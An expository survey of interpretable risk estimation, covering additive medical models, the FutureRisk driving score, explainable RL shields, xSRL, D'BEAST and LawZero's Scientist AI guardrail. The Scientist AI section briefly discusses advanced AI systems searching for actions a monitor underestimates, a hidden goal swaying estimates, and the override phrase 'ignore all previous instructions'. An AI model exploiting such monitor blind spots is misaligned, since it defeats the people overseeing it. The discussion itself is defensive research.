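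log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here p is the risk and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve for one input variable, which a person can view as a graph. Each fⱼₖ covers a pair of variables whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and a person can view it as a coloured map.

The explainable boosting machine is a widely used way to learn these curves. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025), the method cycles through the variables many times, using one variable at a time to fit a small decision tree to the remaining errors. It also adds the most useful pairs of variables and averages the curves over several subsamples of the data. To make a prediction, it looks up one number for each term and adds them.

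In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a model of this kind to predict death from pneumonia. They used 46 input variables from the records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. A patient with a risk of 10% has log-odds of −2.2. Being 86 adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If everything else is average, the total is about −0.85, or a risk of 30%.

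The model was meant to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. But its graph for asthma showed a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Researchers had found the same pattern in the mid-1990s, when a program that learned rules from pneumonia records produced the rule that asthma means lower risk. The pattern arose because patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Using this pattern to send them home would have taken away the treatment that had kept them alive.

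The most accurate model in the 1990s project was a neural network, which had presumably also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma. The team could have corrected that, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns it had learned, so they rejected it and chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight for asthma directly. In the later additive model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients too received earlier or more intensive care. The 1990s team had not noticed either pattern.

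The tests in the previous section would not have caught the error, because the patients with asthma in the test data had also received intensive care. The estimate was right as a forecast of who would die under existing treatment. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the original model is good for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. Finding the error took a person who could read the asthma term and knew how hospitals treat these patients.

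An expert can delete the asthma term without shifting the average prediction, because each curve averages zero over the training data. However, deleting it treats asthma as harmless, and Caruana and colleagues say that patients with asthma are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. The expert can instead redraw the term to raise the risk, but the records contain too few untreated patients to show by how much. The edited part of the estimate is a medical judgement rather than something learned from data.

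Reading the curves also exposed faults in the records. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently treated such rates as normal, and the data showed them as zero. This kind of inspection gets harder as models grow. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, but the same researchers' model of hospital readmission has more than 4,000. Nobody will study them all, so the researchers list the terms that add most to each patient's risk.

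### FutureRisk

Additive models work well when each variable has a meaning of its own. But in traffic, danger depends on how several moving objects will meet, and a physical formula can estimate part of that danger. In *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combine such a formula with a neural network in a score called FutureRisk. It rates a self-driving car's path over four seconds, mainly to distinguish paths that a collision count treats as equally safe, such as one that passes another car with plenty of room and one that misses it by a fraction of a second.

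FutureRisk starts with the time the car needs in order to deal with another road user:

required safety time = reaction time + closing speed / available deceleration + pad

The pad allows for errors in prediction. In a made-up example with a reaction time of 1.0 seconds, a closing speed of 12 metres per second, a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared and a pad of 0.3 seconds, the result is 1.0 + 12/6 + 0.3 = 3.3 seconds, and a person can check every term.

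A neural network then adjusts this figure based on how the two road users move and the kind of encounter. The network can at most halve or double the figure, so the result lies between 1.65 and 6.6 seconds. This result is the median of a range of possible safety times, and the network also sets the width of that range.

Another part of the network estimates when a critical event will happen. A critical event is a collision, or braking or swerving harder than in 95% of the data for that type of encounter. The network divides the four seconds into 20 intervals and estimates the probability that the event happens in each one if it has not happened already. FutureRisk uses these probabilities to calculate the chance of an event by any given time.

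The risk from one road user is roughly the chance that a critical event comes before the required safety time has passed. Suppose, with only two intervals, that the required time has a 20% chance of being under 2 seconds, a 40% chance of being between 2 and 4, and a 40% chance of being longer. Suppose also that the chance of a critical event is 10% by 2 seconds and 35% by 4 seconds. Then

risk = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.30

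The last term uses 35% again because the window ends at four seconds. In the full calculation the weights need not add up to one, and Luo and colleagues test how well the score ranks paths but not whether it is calibrated. A score of 0.30 therefore doesn't mean that three in ten such paths end badly.

Next, the network may add or subtract up to 2 from the log-odds. A risk of 0.30 has log-odds of −0.85, so the correction can move the log-odds anywhere from −2.85 to 1.15, a risk of about 0.05 to 0.76.

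Finally, FutureRisk combines the road users as if their dangers were independent:

total risk = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)(1 − R₃)…

Three road users with risks of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 give a combined risk of about 0.40, and so do ten road users at 0.05 each. A busy street therefore scores higher than an empty one even if no single encounter is dangerous. Luo and colleagues compare paths only when the surrounding traffic is the same.

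### How much of the score is physics

The factor-of-two limit applies only to the safety time, so the network can still change the risk by much more. In the example above, the required time could stay at 3.3 seconds while the network lowered the chance of a critical event to 1% throughout, and the risk would fall from 0.30 to 0.01 before any correction. An operator can see an adjustment, such as a doubled safety time, but not which aspect of the encounter caused it. Nobody can observe the "true" required time, so the network learns the safety-time adjustment only through its effect on the final score.

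Luo and colleagues tested versions with different parts removed on DeepAccident, a set of driving scenes with labelled collisions.

| Version | AUROC for collisions |
|---|---|
| Formula for safety time, with learned event timing | 0.731 |
| The same, with the learned factor and range | 0.764 |
| Full model, with the final correction | 0.793 |

The paper calls the first version the raw prior, but it already contains the learned event timing. A purely analytic score, which combines the safety-time formula with a check for whether the vehicles' outlines overlap, reaches only 0.648. Because this score works differently, the gap of 0.083 only roughly measures the value of event timing, but the formula clearly doesn't account for most of the full model's accuracy. The final correction, which is the hardest part to interpret, adds 0.029.

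The event-timing part has its own training labels, which make it less accurate at spotting collisions. Removing them raises AUROC by 0.028, to 0.821. But among paths with no collision, the correlation between the score and the hardest braking or swerving then drops from 0.276 to 0.082. The labels therefore seem to keep this part closer to what it is named for. Even 0.276 is a weak correlation, though, and it isn't independent evidence, because the labels come from the same measure of braking and swerving.

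The paper also reports that 70.1% of the score is "anchored", and its conclusion attributes roughly that share to the physical formula. For each road user, the calculation is

anchored share = 1 − |final correction| / |log-odds before the correction|

If the log-odds are −0.85 and the correction is 0.25, the share is 71%. This counts everything before the final correction as physics, including the learned factor, range and event timing. It is more accurate to say that the final correction is usually modest compared with the score it adjusts. The score depends more on the correction in the encounters that matter most, those with a critical event, where the median anchored share is 0.700 compared with 0.769 elsewhere.

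The separate parts help to explain a surprising result. In one scene, the driving system VAD had a risk score of 0.975 without hitting anything, while another, UniAD, collided and scored 0.962. VAD's analytic score was zero because no vehicles overlapped within four seconds. The high overall score came from the event-timing part, which responded to another road user whose distance fell from 57.8 metres to 3.4. A reviewer can see this and decide whether the near approach justifies the score. That decision affects how the two systems compare. Over 15 scenes, VAD's average risk is 0.423 and UniAD's is 0.382, but without this scene VAD's would be 0.383.

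FutureRisk scores trajectories after the fact, because its inputs include what every road user actually did during the four seconds. It can help compare driving systems or review recorded journeys, but it cannot warn an operator in time to stop the car.

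## Explaining why an agent's action was judged too dangerous

Unlike FutureRisk, a shield checks the risk of each action before the agent takes it and blocks any action whose risk is above a set limit. To do this, the shield needs a world model, which describes every state the agent can be in and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

An operator whose robot won't move will want to know why, but most shields are large tables that list the permitted actions for each state without giving reasons. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) adds explanations in the form of small trees for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards.

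### How a shield computes risk

The risk of a state is the chance of a safety violation within a chosen number of steps if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

risk of action = Σ P(next state) × risk of next state

One of the test environments is Frozen Lake, a grid of ice with holes in it. On each move, the agent has a 5% chance of slipping in another direction, and the risk limit is 0.075. Suppose a slip would certainly end in a hole and the intended tile has a risk of 0.02. The move's risk is then 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.069, and the shield allows it. If the intended tile had a risk of 0.04, the move's risk would be 0.088 and the shield would block it.

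Rieder and colleagues sort states into four categories.

| Category | Risk of the available actions | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | All within the limit | Every action |
| Critical | Some within the limit, some above it | Only those within the limit |
| Dangerous | All above the limit, but no violation yet | Only the least risky action |
| Unsafe | A violation has already happened | Nothing |

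"Safe" here describes a single action, so an agent that keeps taking permitted risks can face a much higher total risk. For example, the shield allows a move that has a 5% chance of ending in a hole and otherwise leads to a tile with no risk. An agent that makes 20 such moves has a 64% chance of falling in.

### Three levels of explanation

The first level is a decision tree that uses yes-or-no questions to sort a state into one of the four categories. The second is another tree, which shows what the shield allows in critical or dangerous states. The third lists what could happen after a blocked action.

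In an example from the paper, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows that the car may only brake, because the distance is under 5 metres. At the third level, the operator sees that keeping the same speed would take the car to position 5, where even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

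On the frozen lake, the shield stops an agent at position (6, 7) from moving north. To explain this, the program assumes that the agent makes the move and then always takes the safest action. It lists the most likely paths into a hole, adding up their probabilities until the total passes the limit of 0.075. Here the total is 0.08. An operator can follow each path on the map and check whether it is realistic.

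Because the list stops once it passes the limit, 0.08 is a minimum. It is enough to justify the block, but the actual risk could be much higher. An operator considering overriding the shield should therefore also ask for the total risk.

The first tree classifies every state exactly as the shield does. None of the three levels explains why the agent tried to go north, because the neural network that selected the move remains opaque.

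### How small the trees are

Rieder and colleagues measure an explanation by its number of nodes, meaning questions plus final answers. These are the results for a simulated motorway:

| Scene | Table entries | One tree for the whole shield | First-level tree | Second-level tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
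| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

In the last scene, a single tree is about 400 times smaller than the table, and splitting it into levels makes it about five times smaller still. (The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for this scene, just under 70 nodes and an average of 36.) With two lanes and fixed speed, splitting doesn't help because the first-level tree is as large as the single tree. The averages can also include large trees, such as one second-level tree with 81 nodes in the scene with two lanes and variable speed.

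Size is an imperfect measure of how easy an explanation is to understand. An operator who asks about one decision needs to follow only one path through a tree. If the trees for the last scene were evenly balanced, the operator would follow about eight questions in the single tree, or about nine across the two smaller trees. The smaller trees may still help someone who wants to understand the whole shield. Rieder and colleagues did not test this on people, and list a user study as future work.

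People also have to supply the trees with useful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest hole. The three-lane tree is large partly because of special cases in which the car can change lanes and then brake or move back. Adding a quantity that captures these cases would make the tree much smaller, but choosing it takes expert knowledge.

The most serious limit of these explanations is that they depend on the accuracy of the world model. In the three-lane scene with variable speed, the shield was supposed to allow no risk, but the car still crashed a few times in training because the model was slightly wrong. An explanation would then correctly describe the shield's calculation but be wrong about what would happen on the road.

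### xSRL: a learned estimate of danger

For many agents, nobody has a usable world model. Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, instead train a neural network, called a risk critic, on the agent's recorded behaviour. For a given state and action, it estimates

expected cost = average of (c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …)

where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs of safety violations now and at each later step. The discount γ is usually a little below 1 and gives later violations less weight.

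A shield calculates an action's risk as if the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, while the critic estimates it as if the agent will carry on as usual. The critic's estimate also gives less weight to later collisions, so it isn't a plain probability. If a collision counts as 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, a certain collision ten steps away scores about 0.35, the same as a 35% chance of an immediate one.

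A second critic estimates future reward in the same way. An operator who sees both values can tell whether the agent is approaching danger to get a large reward. xSRL displays the two estimates on a graph that groups similar states and shows the agent's actions as arrows between the groups. Some agents have a separate safety policy that takes over when the risk is high. For these agents, a label on each arrow shows whether the task policy or the safety policy chose the action.

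Shefin and colleagues tested the method on 270 people, who watched videos of a simulated agent steering around obstacles while under attack. They answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely. They saw the two values at single moments, the graph without the values, or both.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
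|---|---|---|
| Values only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Both (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Adding the values to the graph made no difference for the unprotected agents, where a warning matters most. For the protected agents, it added 3.7 percentage points, nearly all from one of the three agents tested. Participants also had to say which of two agents was safer. For one type of protection, 83% chose correctly with the graph alone and 70% with the values added. With about 30 people in each group, that difference is four people and could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the values helped.

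The graph is also a rough summary. The normalised error between its risk values and the critic's was 33% to 63%, although the paper's introduction gives a figure below 33.5%. The graph correctly predicted an undisturbed agent's action 63% of the time, but a protected agent's action only about a third of the time. These tests compare the graph with the critic and the agent, so they don't show whether the critic predicts real collisions well. Checking that requires the calibration and AUROC tests described earlier.

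The critic may be more useful to developers. Shefin and colleagues used it to find the riskiest states and forced the agent to take harmful actions there. This reduced the agent's safety score by about 72% at an attack rate of 50%. They then used the critic as a shield that switches to a safety policy when the estimated risk is too high. The shield made the agent much safer under the same attack.

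### D'BEAST: tracing a choice to past mistakes

A risk critic gives a number but not the events that led to it. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) traces a simulated car's choices to particular mistakes in its training. This is possible because the car uses a simple table instead of a neural network. For each state, which includes the car's speed, its position in the lane and any nearby object, the table gives a value for each of nine combinations of steering and pedals. The car chooses the combination with the highest value.

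Every training step updates one value, using the reward received and the best value available in the next state. Irfan and colleagues recorded all of these updates, so they could replay the training exactly with some of them changed. They compared three versions:

- the complete training log
- a log without the "bad experiences", which are steps with a collision, a departure from the road or a lesser hazard
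- a log that keeps these steps but removes their penalties

On the full driving task, the car trained on the complete log reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. The car trained without the penalties and the one trained without the whole experiences never reached it. In an earlier stage of training with a pedestrian, the car trained on the complete log scored 34, the one trained without the whole experiences scored 32, and the one trained without only the penalties scored 10. That last car probably did worst because it still got credit for the progress it made during a dangerous step. In three of the six stages, all three versions did about equally well.

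To explain a single decision, the researchers look for the smallest group of bad experiences that changes it. In one case, the car steered left and braked instead of going straight and accelerating. In episode 435 of its training, it had gone straight in the same state and driven off the road.

| Version of training | Value of steering left and braking, minus value of going straight |
|---|---|
| Complete log | 6.14 |
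| Episode 435's mistake kept, penalty removed | 0.48 |
| Episode 435's mistake removed | −1.49 |

The penalty accounts for most of the preference, but removing it alone would not have changed the choice. The car would have gone straight only if the whole experience had been removed.

Irfan and colleagues examined 47 decisions that came shortly before one of the altered versions failed. In 46 of them, removing or neutralising a small group of bad experiences made the original car choose the same action as the failing version. A single experience was enough in 25. Removing the same number of unrelated bad experiences never changed the choice, which is expected when each update affects only one entry in a table. But removing ordinary experiences of the alternative action changed 6 of the 26 decisions where such experiences existed, so the bad experiences are sometimes only part of the explanation.

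Nine further tests checked whether these experiences matter for driving. In each test, an altered version of the car drove until the decision in question, and then the original took over. The original reached the goal in three of the nine tests, but without the experiences that explained its choice, it failed in all nine.

Several limitations call for caution. Many choices on the full task are nearly ties, so small changes can easily reverse them. About 22% of the updates in the final stage were bad experiences, and the researchers did not test the effect of removing the same number of ordinary ones. They also trained the car only once at each stage. In a neural network, one update can affect many states, so approximate methods would have to replace exact replay of a table. This kind of explanation can show a developer where a preference came from, but it does not show an operator how likely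 the rejected action is to cause harm now.

### Choosing among plausible theories

The critic and the table learn about danger from harm in the agent's own past, and a shield relies on one world model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider what to do when several world models fit the data but give different estimates of the danger. They compare these models, which they call theories, to the members of a wise committee, one of whom is right. If the estimates are averaged, the others may outweigh the correct one. Always using the highest estimate would let one far-fetched theory block every action. The researchers therefore use the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible.

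Suppose that there are three theories:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1% |
| B | 0.30 | 5% |
| C | 0.10 | 40% |

The weighted average is 6.1%. The paper's first rule is to multiply the two numbers in each row and use the theory with the largest product. That theory is C, so the estimate is 40%. If the data are independent and come from an unchanging source, this estimate will eventually be at least as high as the true risk.

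The second rule also works when the data depend on earlier events. It ranks the theories from most to least probable, then divides each theory's probability by the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. It keeps the theories whose share meets a set minimum. B's share is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33, and C's is 0.10. With a minimum of 0.2, the rule drops C and the estimate is 5%. With a minimum of 0.05, it keeps C and the estimate is 40%. If the operator's limit is 10%, the action goes ahead with the first minimum but not with the second.

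To be 95% sure that the estimate never falls below the true risk, the minimum share must be less than 0.05 times the probability that the true theory had before any data. If that probability was 1%, the minimum must be below 0.0005. Unlike a shield, the method works without anyone knowing which theory is true, as long as the true theory is among the candidates.

Either rule could make a warning easier to interpret by identifying the theory responsible. An operator who learns that the system blocked an action because of theory C can look for evidence against C.

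Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simulated game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. Higher rewards are better, but a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. With a very low minimum share, the second rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With a minimum close to 1, explosions were frequent. With values in between, the rule did about as well as the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. In this game, the guarantee therefore meant giving up a lot of reward.

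Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was a 10% risk per action. If the risks are independent, 25 such actions have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion, so an operator also needs to limit the total risk across actions.

### Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, has proposed a system called Scientist AI that could make such estimates about any harm people can describe in words. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's main component, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a given statement is true.

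The training is meant to keep these estimates honest in two ways. First, the training data separate facts, such as measurements and proofs, from claims. If someone wrote "the drug is safe", the data would record only that this person wrote it, and the Predictor would have to judge separately whether the drug is safe. Second, training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, so it has no incentive to please or manipulate anyone.

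A guardrail then uses the Predictor to decide whether to release an answer. It compares the chance of harm with and without the release:

added risk = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

If the added risk reaches a threshold, the system gives no answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the guardrail withholds it. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the added risk in log-odds would be −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75.

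The rule uses log-odds, so it is sensitive to relative changes in the chance of harm. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the chance from one in a million to one in 100,000, which adds 2.3 to the log-odds. But it would release an answer that raised the chance from 30% to 40%, which adds only 0.44. An operator should therefore see both probabilities as well as the decision.

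The rule also assumes that withholding is the safe option. That is reasonable for a question about toxins, but not for a car halfway through overtaking. Bengio and colleagues note that a guardrail for an agent's actions would need a cautious action to fall back on.

### What would make the estimates interpretable

A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that are relevant to the question. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system combines the results into its answer. For the toxin, a relevant statement might be "the user intends to poison someone". Suppose that the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.4, and puts the chance of harm at 0.7 if it is true and 0.03 if it is false:

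chance of harm = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.03 ≈ 0.30

An operator who knows that the user is a toxicologist can dispute the 0.4 and recalculate. The statements are part of the calculation, unlike a post-hoc explanation. But each probability in the calculation comes from an opaque neural network. The Predictor can also answer without the Explainer, and then there are no statements to inspect.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could encode beliefs it cannot express in words. A hidden goal might influence the estimates even if the explanations were coherent. They argue that causing harm in this way would require many coordinated errors, which training should make unlikely. However, they consider the problem only partly solved.

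### The safety argument and its weak points

The paper's main theorem concerns "dangerous" Predictors, which would raise the chance of a specified harm too much even behind the guardrail:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group with similar training error, before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many errors in the same direction. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

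The researchers present this figure only as an illustration. The theorem doesn't assume that the errors are independent, which would be unrealistic because a single false belief (for example, that flattery never harms anyone) could cause thousands of them at once. Nobody can calculate R or C directly, but researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones. Finding many would disprove the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

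The argument also assumes that people have specified the harm and that the data contain enough information to recognise it, since even a perfect Predictor would miss a danger for which it had no evidence. Finally, it assumes that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable total risk, which the threshold for single answers does not ensure.

Another objection is that separating facts from claims would leave the Predictor with few labelled facts about, for instance, people's intentions, because most text outside mathematics and science consists of claims. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor must estimate the truth behind every claim in the data, which gives it practice in all subjects. They regard this as an assumption to test with experiments.

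The evidence so far is mainly theoretical. The code for the simulated game is public, but the 2026 paper gives only requirements, not a finished algorithm, for sorting facts from claims. It calls for training a Predictor from scratch and suggests that adapting an existing language model could provide early evidence. LawZero has also proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that it wants to use Scientist AI to monitor the most advanced AI systems and block their harmful actions. Such systems might search for actions whose risk the Predictor underestimates. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem, and the 2026 safety argument does not cover inputs designed to mislead the Predictor. LawZero expects some familiar tricks to fail, because the Predictor would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as a record of what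 somebody wrote rather than as a command. However, an agent that found an error in the Predictor's view of the world could exploit it without such tricks.

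## What an interpretable model costs in accuracy

A doctor can check every point in a 2HELPS2B score, but might still prefer an opaque model if it predicted seizures better. Researchers disagree about how often people have to choose between interpretability and accuracy. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accuracy and simplicity generally conflict. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped develop RiskSLIM and FasterRisk, argues that they don't for many kinds of data.

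### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

Breiman called the conflict between interpretability and accuracy the Occam dilemma. Rudin quotes his view that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". Some of his evidence came from decision trees, which he had helped to develop. He gave them an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. His random forests predict better by combining many trees, but he accepted that no doctor could interpret fifty trees at once.

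Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, disagreed with Breiman in a published comment. He reported that on one dataset, every model with 27 to 36 input variables had done equally well in tests, and a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that the scorecard was an exception.

Rudin thinks interpretable models are usually as accurate as complex ones. Her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' notes and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could understand the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data. Rudin says interpretability made the predictions in that project more accurate.

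Breiman and Rudin also mean different things by "simple". Breiman seems to have had in mind linear models and the decision trees of the 1980s, which programs built by rules of thumb because computers were too slow to search for the best tree. Rudin includes additive models and fully optimised trees, as long as they fit on an index card or a sheet of paper. They could both be right, since a model that fits a straight line for age may lose accuracy that a model with a curve keeps.

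### The Rashomon set

Rudin's main argument starts from an observation that Breiman made himself: many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small tolerance, ε, of the lowest:

Rashomon set = {models f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε}

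Suppose the best model relates age to risk by a complicated curve. If the Rashomon set is large, it also contains all the curves close to this one. Some of them are smoother, and one may be simple enough to read. Choosing that one lowers accuracy by at most ε.

Noise, or chance variation in outcomes, tends to enlarge the set of models with nearly equal accuracy. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have true risks of 30% and 32%. A complex model gives each group its own risk, while a simple one gives both 31%. The simple model's Brier score is about 0.214, only 0.0001 worse than the complex model's. Even with 1,000 patients in each group, analysts could not establish from the data that the risks differ, because chance alone often produces a gap of two percentage points. Noise also makes complex models fit chance patterns in the training data. They then do worse in tests, which leads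 analysts towards simpler models.

A photograph either shows a chair or does not, so a model that can recognize chairs can be certain of the answer. If a simple model cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of picture, only one of which contains a chair, it has to give both a 50% probability of containing one. Its Brier score is then 0.25 worse than that of a model that can distinguish them.

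The argument therefore does not apply to most problems with images and language, as Rudin acknowledges. It also holds only where simple models can come close to the accuracy of complex ones. Suppose a machine fails only when an odd number of its three switches are on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the others. Knowing the state of one or two switches does not help predict failure, so an additive model with curves and pairs would do no better than guessing. A small decision tree could represent the rule exactly, but someone would have to think of trying one.

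Even when both conditions hold, the argument shows only that an accurate simple model probably exists. Finding it can take a long search, as it did for RiskSLIM. The size of ε also matters, because a researcher may consider two models equally good when a hospital would not.

Breiman's view that accuracy and interpretability conflict is also unproven, although philosophers and computer scientists often take it for granted. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, know of no proof and doubt that one is possible while "interpretability" has no agreed definition. The size of any loss in accuracy has to be measured by experiment.

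### Comparisons on tables of data

Most of the experiments use tables in which each column is a meaningful quantity, such as age or income. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether that is enough depends on which errors the more complex model would have prevented.

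Additive models have since narrowed the gap. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty datasets. They tried many settings for each model, in 68,500 runs altogether, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. An additive model could still be less accurate on a particular dataset.

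A large medical comparison gives a clearer idea of the size of the differences in accuracy. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used answers from 442,067 people in a US health survey to identify those who had ever had a heart attack, about 5.7% of them. Earlier studies of this survey had reported AUROCs of about 0.89, and all ten of the researchers' models matched that figure. The researchers then removed two variables that often result from doctors having already found heart disease: a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest scan.

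| Model | AUROC with the two variables | AUROC without them |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| Explainable boosting machine (additive) | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost (many combined trees) | 0.8930 | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost (many combined trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 |
| TabICL (tabular foundation model) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

Adding the two variables improved every model by about 0.05, while the best and worst of the ten models differed by only 0.0045 without them. Rudin's argument predicts this pattern for noisy data. The additive model was also faster, scoring 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about 19 minutes with its default settings.

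Credit data gave a similar result. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from the following three years. The explainable boosting machine had an AUROC of 0.674, compared with 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.665 for logistic regression. The researchers did not tune these models extensively, so better settings might have put XGBoost ahead. An opaque model can also help build a simpler interpretable one, even if nobody intends to deploy the opaque model. The researchers used XGBoost to find the ten most important of the 87 input variables, and an additive model with only those ten was almost as accurate as one with all 87.

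Accuracy also depends on which interpretable model is used. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested nine interpretable methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and seven, including four of the same methods, on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. For numerical outcomes, the explainable boosting machine ranked first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Plain linear models did much worse. For yes-or-no outcomes, which include most risk estimates, the explainable boosting machine had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability formula, did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them.

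Billa and colleagues then tried to use a dataset's properties, such as its size and how much the two outcomes overlap, to predict which method would do best. This worked for numerical outcomes but failed for yes-or-no ones. Anyone building a risk model should therefore try several interpretable methods. The study did not test any opaque models, so it cannot show how much accuracy any of these methods loses by being interpretable.

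### Where opaque models win

CatBoost and XGBoost are no longer the strongest competitors. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that has already been through training on many other tables. It receives the labelled rows of a new table as part of its input and predicts the remaining rows without further training. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared one such model, TabICLv2, with older methods on four collections of datasets. These are the average accuracies:

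| Collection | Datasets | Explainable boosting machine | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT | 181 | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The additive model was about level with CatBoost on two collections and one or two percentage points behind on the other two. It trailed TabICLv2 on all four, making about 30% more errors on TALENT, the largest. On 119 datasets with numerical outcomes, the additive model's average error was 12% higher than CatBoost's and 25% higher than TabICLv2's.

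These gaps are much larger than in the heart study, probably partly because the models had less data. Eisenberg and colleagues limited the training data to 1,600 rows, while the heart models had about 265,000. A model that has learned from other tables has an advantage when data are scarce, but with hundreds of thousands of rows, a simpler model can learn most of what the table contains. The collections probably also include problems with less noise than a health survey.

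Newer foundation models have a wider lead over CatBoost. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons, on 51 datasets. The foundation model TabFM is rated 1,883, while CatBoost is rated 1,468 even when several tuned versions are combined. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point gap means the higher-rated model should win ten comparisons for every one it loses. A win by 0.0001 counts as much as a win by 0.1, so the ratings show how often TabFM is better but not by how much. Even so, the ratings make older evidence less reassuring. Kruschel and colleagues first released their study in September 2024, and an additive model that matched the best opaque models then may not match today's.

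Some researchers try to keep a foundation model's accuracy while making its last step readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) introduces KernelICL, which predicts a weighted average of the outcomes of training cases, so a user can see how much each case counted. On 55 datasets its accuracy was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the original model's. In tests by Eisenberg and colleagues on the 181 TALENT datasets, versions of KernelICL scored 80.3% and 80.6%, more than two points below TabICLv2. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different datasets and foundation models, but the loss of accuracy may not always be negligible.

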